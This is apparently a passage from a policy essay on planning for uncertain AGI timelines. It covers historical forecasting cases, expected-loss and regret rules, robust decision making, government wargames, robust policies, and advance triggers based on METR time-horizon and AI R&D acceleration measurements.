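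Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, read the report in London. By his own account the report irritated him, and within days he had thought of a way round the problem while crossing a street. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in 1932. It has no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the first reaction would cause two more, those would cause four, and so on. After 80 doublings the number of reactions would pass a million billion billion, about the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

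Szilard did not know which element would do this, or whether any would. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He tested or considered several candidates, including beryllium and indium, but none worked. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that the patent no longer needed to be secret. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons made uranium break apart. Szilard heard the news in January and cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter. On 2 December 1942, a little over nine years after Rutherford's speech, a team led by Enrico Fermi started the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor in Chicago.

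Rutherford was right that the known method wouldn't work, but he wrongly concluded that no method would. The neutron had been discovered only a year earlier, and physicists knew little about what it could do. The evidence in 1933 justified giving atomic energy a low probability, but not dismissing it as "moonshine". Rutherford may have been less dismissive when he advised the government than he was in public. Maurice Hankey, a senior defence official, is said to have recalled that Rutherford privately advised him to keep an eye on the subject.

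Szilard's decision to experiment was good even if he also thought success unlikely. Suppose a year of experiments cost £2,000, and finding a chain reaction a year sooner would have been worth £20 million to Britain. The experiments would have been worthwhile if they had more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of finding one. His decision would have been just as good if uranium, like indium, had turned out not to sustain a chain reaction.

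The harm from Rutherford's dismissal is much harder to judge. His dismissal didn't stop Szilard, and Hahn and Strassmann weren't looking for a source of power. If more physicists had taken the idea seriously and found fission in 1934, Nazi Germany would have had five more years before the war to work on a bomb. Rutherford's overconfidence may have done no harm, but that would be luck and wouldn't make his reasoning any better.

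### The swine flu programme of 1976

In February 1976 a soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. The virus was a type found in pigs, and experts believed it was related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed at least half a million Americans. Blood tests suggested that about 200 other soldiers had caught it. In March, David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country, and on the 24th President Gerald Ford announced he would ask Congress for $135 million to do it.

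In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), written for the next administration, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reconstructed the decision. By their account, experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic ranged from about 2% to 20%. In his memo, Sencer called a pandemic a "strong possibility" and gave no number. The warning grew stronger as it passed up through the government, until the health secretary wrote that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year.

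Vaccinations began on 1 October, by which time no outbreak had followed the one at Fort Dix. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December after reports that some of the roughly 45 million people vaccinated had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. Later analysis found about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 450 in all, and about 30 of the vaccinated people who developed the syndrome died. The pandemic never came, newspapers called the programme a fiasco, and Sencer lost his job.

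The decision to prepare looks much better if one uses only what officials knew in March. Take the lowest estimate, 2%, and a pandemic far milder than that of 1918, killing 50,000 Americans. If vaccination would prevent half of those deaths, the programme would save

$$0.02\times 0.5\times 50{,}000=500$$

lives on average, at about $270,000 each. At 20% it would save 5,000. Officials had no good reason to expect the paralysis, but even if they had foreseen the 30 deaths, the expected benefit would have been much larger. Had a pandemic struck that winter, the same decision would probably have made Sencer a hero.

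Officials could also have made the vaccine and stored it until a second outbreak appeared. The objection was that flu can spread faster than doctors can distribute a vaccine, which then takes about two weeks to work. If stored vaccine would have prevented 30% of 50,000 pandemic deaths, and vaccinating at once would have prevented 50%, then vaccinating at once would have saved 10,000 more lives in a pandemic. It would also have caused about 30 deaths whether or not a pandemic came. Counting only deaths, it would have been the better choice if the probability of a pandemic was above 0.3%.

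With a 2% chance of a pandemic, as in March, that favours vaccinating at once. By October the virus had had eight months to spread and apparently hadn't, so the chance of a pandemic that winter was lower, possibly below 0.3%. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised officials for treating making and using the vaccine as a single decision. Making it was a sensible response to the evidence from Fort Dix, but giving it to 45 million healthy people was a separate choice, which officials could have based on the better evidence they had by October.

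## Choosing a plan when the experts may be wrong in either direction

Comparing a precaution's cost with the loss it would prevent works for one measure at a time. But governments usually have to choose between whole plans, because money and staff committed to preparing for one future aren't available for another. They also have to choose before anyone knows whether AGI will come sooner or later than expected.

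### Three plans and three rules

Suppose a ministry has three draft plans for the years through 2031. The soon plan spends heavily on security and emergency support for workers, and cancels most projects that take a decade. The late plan keeps those projects and does not prepare for AGI. The mixed plan pays for the most urgent security work and keeps the best long projects. The losses below are invented.

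| Plan | Loss if AGI comes | Loss if it doesn't | Expected loss at 5% | At 20% | At 60% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon | 40 | 15 | 16.25 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| Late | 100 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Mixed | 50 | 5 | 7.25 | 14 | 32 | 10 |

The expected loss is the average of a plan's two losses, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If *p* is the chance that AGI comes by the end of 2031, the expected losses are

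$$\text{soon: } 15+25p, \qquad \text{late: } 100p, \qquad \text{mixed: } 5+45p.$$

The late plan has the lowest expected loss if *p* is below about 9%, the mixed plan from there to 50%, and the soon plan above 50%. The ministry therefore only needs to know which of these ranges *p* falls in. For the end of 2031, Ord and the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave about 20%, while Scott Alexander and the Metaculus forecasters gave just under 40%. With these losses, they would all choose the mixed plan. Kokotajlo, who gave 50% or more, would choose the soon plan, and Bouchard, who gave well under 1 in 1,000, would choose the late plan.

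The mixed plan is also fairly safe if the ministry has misjudged the probability. If the true chance is 60%, it costs only 2 units more on average than the soon plan, while the late plan costs 30 more.

Another rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. A plan's regret in a given future is its loss minus the loss of the best plan for that future. If AGI comes, the best plan is the soon plan, with a loss of 40, so the mixed plan's regret is 10. If AGI doesn't come, the best plan has no loss and the mixed plan's regret is 5. The mixed plan's largest regret is therefore 10, compared with 15 for the soon plan and 60 for the late plan, so a ministry following this rule would choose the mixed plan.

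A more cautious ministry might look only at each plan's worst loss. That rule favours the soon plan, which never loses more than 40.

Neither rule requires a probability, which is useful when experts disagree, but ignoring probability can lead to bad choices. If AGI had a one-in-a-million chance of arriving by 2031, the worst-case rule would still favour the soon plan, and the ministry would almost certainly lose 15 units for nothing.

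Another weakness of the regret rule is that its answer depends on which other plans are on the list. Suppose an official adds a drastic plan that loses 10 if AGI comes and 60 if it doesn't. Its largest regret is 60, so the rule doesn't select it. But the lowest achievable loss if AGI comes is now 10 instead of 40. The mixed plan's largest regret rises to 40 and the soon plan's to 30, so under the rule the ministry should switch from the mixed plan to the soon plan, although neither plan has changed. Anyone using the rule should first remove plans that nobody would seriously adopt.

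### A compromise can be the worst choice

The mixed plan does well here because of the invented losses. Compared with the late plan, it adds 5 units of loss if AGI doesn't come and avoids 50 if it does, or 10 units avoided for each unit added. The soon plan adds 15 and avoids 60, or 4 avoided for each unit added.

Now suppose that the mixed plan loses 90 if AGI comes and 10 if it doesn't, so it saves only one unit for each unit spent. Its expected loss is 10 + 80*p*, which is lower than the late plan's only if *p* is above 50%, and lower than the soon plan's only if *p* is below about 9%. Both can't be true, so the mixed plan is never the best choice. At 20%, the late and soon plans both lose 20 on average, and the mixed plan loses 26. The ministry would also reject the mixed plan under the regret rule. It should choose the late plan if *p* is below 20% and the soon plan if *p* is above it.

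Real compromises can fail like this when a measure works only once it is nearly complete. A company that protects half of the computers holding its AI model may still let a thief copy it from the other half. A retraining budget too small to open any centres costs money and trains nobody. By contrast, even a small team hired to test AI systems can find some dangers. A planner who wants to compromise therefore has to check what half of each measure would achieve.

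### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed robust decision making (RDM) for cases where nobody can agree on the probabilities. It grew out of an earlier argument about war simulations. After Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and while a British force was still sailing there, sceptics at RAND challenged the people who built the simulations to predict the fighting. The builders declined, saying that their models gave insight, not predictions. In RDM, analysts run a model many times to find out what would make a plan fail, which doesn't require the model to predict well.

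An analysis usually goes through five steps, often more than once:

1. The people involved agree on their goals, the actions available and what they are unsure about, and analysts build a model that connects them.
2. The analysts test each plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
3. They look for the conditions that separate the futures where a plan succeeds from those where it fails.
4. They compare the plans under those conditions.
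5. They design better plans and test those.

The aim is a robust plan, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe a study by Robalino and Lempert that compared carbon taxes, subsidies for cleaner technology and a combination of the two. The model had 30 uncertain inputs. A search program found 1,611 sets of input values that fitted economic history from 1950 to 2000, yet some led to about ten times the mid-21st-century emissions of others.

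Taxes alone did best where clean technology spread easily and climate change did little damage. The combination did best under most other conditions, and where it wasn't the best, its regret was small. Robalino and Lempert then had a computer search for plausible futures that would overturn this conclusion, and it found none.

Water agencies face a similar problem. Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues (2019) explain in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that water planning has become harder because conditions appear to be moving away from those of the recent past. For the Colorado River basin, analysts worked out the best set of projects for each of many possible futures. Their strategy started with the projects that appeared in most of those sets and postponed the others until it was clearer which future was coming.

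AGI planners can copy that approach, but they know less about what they are modeling than water analysts, who know how rivers and reservoirs behave. Nobody has a tested model of what AGI would do to employment or security, so running an invented one thousands of times would mostly show the consequences of its builders' assumptions. That can still be useful if it reveals which assumption a plan depends on.

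### Do the scenarios hide a forecast?

Whether a plan "does well in a wide range of futures" depends on how large a regret the ministry will accept. Suppose it calls a plan acceptable at a given probability if the plan's expected loss is within 10 units of the best plan's. The original mixed plan is then the most robust, because it is acceptable at every probability, while the soon plan is acceptable only above about 7% and the late plan only up to about 27%. If the ministry tolerates a gap of only 4 units, the soon plan becomes the most robust, since it is acceptable over a range of 70 percentage points and the mixed plan over 68. Mogensen and Thorstad could find no guidance from RDM's developers on how small a regret has to be.

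An older rule, the domain criterion, doesn't need such a threshold. It favours the plan that is *best* over the widest range of probabilities. That is the soon plan, which is best over a range of 50 percentage points, compared with 41 for the mixed plan and 9 for the late plan.

Mogensen and Thorstad compare these two rules to elections in which every possible probability has a vote. Under the domain criterion, each probability votes for the plan that is best at that probability. Under RDM's rule, it votes for every plan that is acceptable at that probability. They argue that the second system is better because similar plans don't split the vote. Suppose the ministry adds a stricter version of the soon plan, with losses of 39 if AGI comes and 18 if it doesn't. The stricter version is best above 75%, which leaves the original best only from 50% to 75%. The mixed plan now wins under the domain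 criterion because the two versions of the soon plan split the votes above 50%. Under RDM's rule, with a tolerance of 10 units, the mixed plan is the most widely acceptable both before and after the addition.

A deeper problem with both rules is that counting percentage points treats every probability from 0% to 100% as equally important. If that means equally likely to be correct, the average probability is 50%, and the ministry has committed itself to a 50% chance of AGI by 2031 without looking at any evidence. This weakens the case for a method whose appeal is that it doesn't need a single probability. Mogensen and Thorstad trace the objection to the statistician Leonard Savage.

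They suggest one could reply that the range might represent evidence too vague to support any single number. In that case, none of the probabilities in the range is the correct one, and it makes no sense to ask how likely each is to be correct. But they aren't sure this reply will persuade people, partly because RDM's developers often describe probabilities as "unknown", which implies that a correct one exists.

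The reply doesn't work at all when analysts count possible futures instead of weighing them by probability, because only one future will happen. Suppose a team writes ten scenarios for 2031 and AGI arrives in eight of them. A plan designed for early AGI will do well in most of the scenarios and look robust, but only because of which scenarios the team chose to write. A team of sceptics could make a plan designed for late AGI look robust in the same way.

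RDM is more convincing when planners use it to find where the best choice changes. Robalino and Lempert also did this, by mapping which policy was better for each combination of two probabilities. In the ministry's case, the best choice changes when the chance of AGI reaches 9% and again at 50%. Officials who disagree about whether the chance is 15% or 40% don't need to settle it, because the same choice is best at both. They still need a rough probability.

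Mogensen and Thorstad also point out that nobody can yet show from experience that RDM leads to better long-term decisions, because the results of those decisions are decades away.

### What governments have rehearsed

People who design official scenarios and exercises must also choose which futures to include. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND has run hundreds of crisis simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. In the American security version, participants act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. They must recommend a response to an emergency that is also a sign of where AI is heading.

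RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on economic and social effects covers 26 games between April 2025 and May 2026. A game typically lasted two hours and had ten to sixteen players, including former officials, business leaders and AI policy experts. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining and unemployment schemes could respond. They also saw that income tax revenue would fall just as demand for public spending rose. They found no good answer to competition with China, because adopting AI faster could worsen unrest at home and slowing down could mean losing ground abroad.

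In another seven games, covered in RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on "societal warfare", China exploits Americans' anger about lost jobs and unsafe AI, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Players struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond. Other games dealt with loss of control over AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on Europe covers 17 games that took place there or used European scenarios.

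The players' agreement about job losses is weaker evidence than it seems, because RAND asked them to respond to a given crisis, not to judge how likely it was. A game like this helps fill in the first column of the loss table, by showing what a government would want to have ready if AGI came, but not the second column, which lists the losses from making those preparations if AGI didn't come.

Some governments have explored AI scenarios themselves. In spring 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* reports that people from government, universities and business took part. In Britain, the Government Office for Science has published five AI scenarios for testing policies (Aldane, 2026, *UK government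 sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). The office's earlier set, from 2023, included a scenario called "AI Disappoints", in which progress falls short of expectations. Including such a scenario makes officials consider how useful their preparations would be without AGI.

Wilkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* that leading AI laboratories have also started running their own war games.

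People disagree about whether governments give early AGI too much weight or too little. Ord thinks they do far too little to prepare for it, and expects many ministers to pick whichever credible date suits them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose restricting people on the basis of contested forecasts, would presumably object if a government treated a vivid game as evidence that the crisis was coming.

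Sarma and colleagues at RAND give a reason to rehearse extreme cases anyway. They compare AGI to a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on its probability. They add that plans for difficult futures are often useful in easier ones. This is a good argument for exercises and written plans, which cost little, but a much weaker one for expensive commitments, where the ministry has to know roughly how likely the future is.

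### Which policies depend on the date

Some of the proposals from these games don't depend on AGI arriving early. Sarma and colleagues divide policies into robust ones, which are worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a different technology, and ones that make sense only on a particular timeline. The robust policies mostly build general capacity, such as expert staff, facilities for testing AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums where countries can coordinate. They also include safety research for AI companies, and better forecasting and measurement for research funders.

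Some policies depend on a timeline. Strict safety requirements in the near term assume that AGI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs assumes that it isn't.

The same test works on ideas from the games. Players in the economic games wanted emergency funds that governments could approve in advance. According to *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), players in a game about AI-assisted biology wanted better disease surveillance and early warning. The table applies the test to six policies.

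| Policy | If AGI comes by 2031 | If it comes much later or never |
|---|---|---|
| Government staff who can test AI systems | They may find dangers before a system goes on sale | They can still test ordinary AI products |
| Disease surveillance | It may detect an AI-assisted attack | It can detect natural outbreaks |
| Emergency income support, approved in advance | Payments can start quickly | It costs little until the government uses it |
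| Trials of a universal basic income | The government has some evidence about what works | The trials cost money and may answer a question nobody needs to ask |
| Strict safety requirements now | They may prevent a disaster | They may burden small companies and useful research |
| Waiting for job losses before preparing | Help comes too late | The government avoids paying for programmes it doesn't need |

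The first three policies are useful in both columns, so a planner can support them without taking a position on when AGI will arrive. The last two depend most clearly on being right about the date. Trials of a basic income fall in between, since people might want the results for reasons unrelated to AI.

A policy's place in the table can change with its design. Testers who know only today's language models would be less useful if AGI came from another method, so Sarma and colleagues favour broad expertise over bets on one technical approach. Safety requirements would be a smaller bet if they expired after three years unless lawmakers renewed them.

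Policies that don't depend on when AGI arrives may still depend on other disputed beliefs. Sarma and colleagues say the United States should support domestic AI research, infrastructure and training continuously, whatever the timeline, because research programmes take years to mature and are expensive to stop and restart. This assumes that faster American AI progress is good in every future. Larsen, Dean and colleagues disagree in *AI 2040*, a scenario from the group behind *AI 2027*. They want humanity to delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. In their view, subsidising faster progress could increase the loss if AGI came soon.

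The value of their own plan depends heavily on when superintelligence could be built. If companies could build it by 2030, a delay would allow ten more years to make it safe. If nobody could build it before 2045, governments would have spent years negotiating and enforcing an agreement to prevent something nobody could yet do. Some parts of the agreement, such as ways for countries to check on one another's AI projects, might still be useful later.

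When time may be very short, governments can also choose between robust policies by speed. Sarma and colleagues advise starting immediately and prioritizing measures that governments can carry out quickly. A small testing team can begin work within months, whereas a new benefits system may take years.

### Hedging without betting everything on an early date

Even with a good list of robust policies, some work will help only if AGI comes soon and some only if it comes late. In the Forethought essay, Ord recommends hedging by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He also wants the portfolio to include work for a late arrival.

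A simple model shows how far this might shift a budget. Suppose a funder divides money between work for early AGI and work for late AGI, and each doubling of spending on either brings a fixed gain if that future comes. Let *p* be the chance of early AGI and *a* the number of times larger the gain is in that case. The best share for early AGI is then

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)}.$$

With *p* at 20% and equal gains, the share for early AGI is 20%. If the gain from preparing is three times as large for early AGI, the share rises to 43%. The rest goes to late AGI, because the first projects in each group do more good than later ones. If every additional project were as good as the first, the funder should put everything into one group, and with these numbers that would be late AGI. The case for a portfolio depends on both diminishing returns and uncertainty about the date.

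Nobody can measure *a*, and people who fear early AGI could choose a large value to justify spending almost everything on preparing for it. Ord thinks governments neglect early arrival and AI safety workers may neglect late arrival, so his advice can mean more short-term work for a ministry and more long-term work for an AI safety organisation.

Long projects belong in the portfolio because the risk of finishing too late removes only part of their value. On Ord's timeline, a five-year project such as writing a book keeps about 80% of its value. By the same method, a ten-year project would keep about 59%, since his distribution implies a 41% chance that the end of 2036 is too late. On Kokotajlo's forecast, a five-year project would keep only 37% to 50%.

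The calculation assumes that all the benefit comes at once, in the fifth year, but many long projects pay off gradually. A project whose benefits came evenly between the fifth and twelfth years would keep about 65% of its value on Ord's timeline. Some projects would also be partly useful if AI came first, which would raise the figure. For example, a student who left a doctorate after three years because AGI had arrived would still know the subject.

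Ord gives examples of long projects that paid off. He nearly didn't write his book *The Precipice* because he feared that AGI was too close, but the book came out in time to have an influence. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which Ord had never heard of. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments seek their advice. Ord picked these successes with hindsight, so they don't show how often such projects work, only that people can wrongly dismiss a five-year project as too slow.

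The part of a portfolio meant for long timelines should also differ from the part meant for short ones. If transformative AI comes in 2028, the president and the leading companies will probably be the same as today. Ord suggests that by 2035 unemployment could be in double digits, public opinion about AI could be much stronger, and China could have invaded Taiwan, cutting off the West's main source of chips. A detailed agreement with today's AI companies would be most useful if transformative AI comes early. When planning for a later arrival, Ord would be more open to proposals that have no chance in today's politics, and would spend less time following AI news.

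A ministry can divide its budget between these possibilities, but a person choosing a career usually has to pick one and leave the rest to others. The risk is that everyone picks the same one. If all the new researchers take urgent short-term jobs because they have heard that AGI may be close, nobody will be training the people who would be needed in the 2040s. A funder who reads hundreds of applications is more likely than any applicant to notice this gap, and can pay some people to fill it.

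## Deciding in advance what would change the plan

A ministry that adopts the mixed plan today may learn within a year that AGI is closer or further away than it thought. It could postpone expensive measures until the evidence improves, if it would still have time to carry them out. It can also decide now which evidence would make it change the plan, before anyone has a reason to dismiss that evidence. A *trigger* is an observable event chosen in advance for this purpose. It can start either a response that officials have already prepared or a review of the plan.

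### How long a planner can wait

Waiting saves money if AGI turns out to be far off, and officials who design a response later can fit it to the systems that exist by then. The limit is the time a response takes. Let *W* be the warning a trigger gives, meaning the time between the trigger and the date when the response has to be ready. Let *d* be the time officials need to notice the trigger and agree to act, and *R* the time the response then takes. Waiting for the trigger works only if

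$$d+R\le W.$$

Suppose a programme to protect government computers takes 24 months, officials need three months to agree on it, and the trigger gives 18 months' warning. To finish in time, the ministry would have to start nine months before the trigger. Since it can't know when the trigger will occur, it has to start now or choose an earlier trigger.

Doing part of a response in advance can leave less to do later. For example, a government can pass a law on emergency income support now and start payments only once job losses occur.

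### Waiting for multiweek software projects

Sarma and colleagues suggest reviewing plans that assume AGI will arrive late if AI becomes able to complete multiweek software projects on its own or substantially automates more than 50% of AI research.

METR's time horizons allow a rough estimate of when AI might reach the multiweek trigger. The shortest multiweek project is two working weeks, or 80 hours. In May 2026 METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at 50% success. Getting from 16 hours to 80 takes

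$$\log_2\frac{80}{16}\approx 2.3$$

doublings. That is about 9 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and 16 months if it doubles every seven. Counting from May 2026, the trigger would come between about February and September 2027.

A three-year programme that had to be ready by then should have begun in 2024. Other responses may not be needed until AI can do much longer tasks. The table shows how much time the trigger would leave before AI could do tasks that take a person one year (2,000 working hours) or three years.

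| Growth in time horizon | Doublings | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 80 hours | 2.3 | 9 months | 16 months |
| 80 to 2,000 hours | 4.6 | 19 months | 33 months |
| 80 to 6,000 hours | 6.2 | 25 months | 44 months |

If the ministry started a three-year programme when the trigger came, it would finish in time in only one of the four cases, where AI has to reach three-year tasks and the horizon doubles every seven months. In the other three, it would finish 3 to 17 months late.

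These dates depend on what counts as completing a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 50% horizon doesn't mean a model has a 50% chance of completing every task of that length. On tasks close to its 50% horizon of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A ministry that wanted 80% success would start from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching 80 hours from there would take 4.7 doublings, or 19 to 33 months.

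These software tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. The times recorded for humans are closer to what a new hire would need than to what someone who knows the project would need. AI could therefore pass the 80-hour mark while still failing at ordinary two-week projects in an office.

The starting point is uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the faster rate, the trigger would come in less than five months if the true figure in May was 37 hours instead of 16, and in 14 months if it was 7 hours.

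Doublings may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. Above 30 minutes, each doubling was about equally hard. That supports using a steady doubling time for longer tasks, but nobody knows whether the pattern continues up to tasks that take a year.

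### How much evidence is enough

A trigger is useful only if it could change what the ministry does. With the invented losses used to compare the three plans, the mixed plan was best if the chance of AGI by the end of 2031 was between 9% and 50%. A ministry whose estimate starts at 20% should therefore look for evidence strong enough to move that estimate below 9% or above 50%.

This is easier to calculate with odds. A 20% chance is odds of 0.25, and the limits of 9% and 50% are odds of about 0.1 and 1. When new evidence arrives, the ministry multiplies its odds by how many times more likely that evidence is if AGI is coming by 2031 than if it isn't. To switch to the soon plan, it needs evidence more than four times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't, and to switch to the late plan, it needs evidence more than 2.5 times as likely if AGI isn't coming by then as if it is.

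Many news stories about AI do not meet this standard. A record score on a familiar test is likely whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050, so it should hardly change the odds of either date. The ministry can also combine several weaker pieces of evidence, but if one new model sets records on five tests, it should not count them as five separate advances.

### What the 2026 readings show

Mythos Preview reached the limit of METR's test before anyone could tell whether AI had met the multiweek trigger. When METR added the model to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. An official waiting for a reliable reading of 80 hours could not have gotten one from those tasks, however capable the models were.

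METR published a broader set of tests on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) called their update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. AI kept improving exponentially at some tasks but was weaker where the work required judgment. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful.

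Results from real work are mixed. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These are the company's own estimates, but it probably would not have published the 25% figure if it were trying to exaggerate its progress.

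*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data of this kind from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can do in practice are much shorter than METR's trend implies. It also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the trend predicted. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A planner who had defined the multiweek trigger by messy projects would conclude that AI was still some way from meeting it.

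Progress towards RAND's other trigger, automating 50% of AI research, is just as hard to judge. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. One more doubling would take it past 50%. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and Claude worked under human supervision, which may not be what Sarma and colleagues meant by "substantially automated". OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks of one length, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 26% or RAND's 50%.

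A later estimate came from METR, an outside organization that had 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own capability index gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

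A doubling of overall progress may mean that AI has sped up researchers' work by much more. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If the two had contributed equally and only algorithms sped up, algorithmic progress would have to triple for the total to double. Algorithmic progress also depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that a doubling of overall progress implies labour sped up by about 4 to 9 times, or perhaps 10 because discoveries get harder.

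Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive in informal polls, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered those answers very weak evidence. If Cotra is roughly right, a trigger based on researchers' productivity would give more warning than one based on overall progress, but productivity would be harder to measure.

METR's findings led the *AI 2027* forecasters to shorten their timelines. Lifland's median for an AI that can take over AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi. The forecasters now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo had put the chance of such a system arriving by January 2029 at only 28%. These revisions show how informative the forecasters found METR's report, but a ministry shouldn't count them as additional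 evidence.

Suppose the ministry thinks METR's result would have had a 60% chance if AGI were coming by 2031 and a 20% chance if it weren't. Its odds on AGI by 2031 then triple from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of 43%. That is still within the range for the mixed plan, but it would pass 50% after another result that was only 1.4 times as likely if AGI were coming by then as if it weren't. The ministry should therefore have the soon plan ready to start, and should begin the parts that take longest.

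### How triggers fail

Companies can raise a score without making AI better at the work the test is meant to measure. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversational style, submitted it to the leaderboard LM Arena, and released a substantially different version to the public. They also note that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. A trigger is safer if it uses private tasks written by people the companies don't pay, and if those tasks are replaced regularly.

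The best evidence may also stay inside the companies. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. That is a real drawback of openness, but the redactions leave governments relying on METR's judgment.

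Evidence from public models can also arrive late. The Indian Express reports that three of Anthropic's models had finished training between July and October and were still unreleased in November. If time horizons double every four months, a four-month delay means the public sees half the current horizon. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, without a lasting change in its rate. The internal models made that argument much harder to believe.

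Independent experiments could fill some of the gap. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up. One small task is weak evidence about research as a whole, but METR could repeat the experiment with each new model without any secret data.

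People can disagree about whether a company has crossed a threshold even when the threshold is a clear number. Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 defines "dramatic" acceleration as AI progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speedup must plausibly be due to AI. In its IPO filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stands.

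METR's central estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold of 2, but the interval extends well to either side, so the numbers can support either answer. The baseline also matters, because METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anyone who sets a threshold like this should also decide in advance which index and baseline to use, who makes the judgment, and whether uncertainty counts for or against crossing. Under a cautious rule, a one-in-four chance that the threshold has been crossed might be enough.

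A company that judges its own thresholds can also make mistakes in its own favour. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case that its models posed very little risk of automating research with catastrophic results. The case relied on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence. METR later reviewed the August report (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026) and agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

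### Promises to pause

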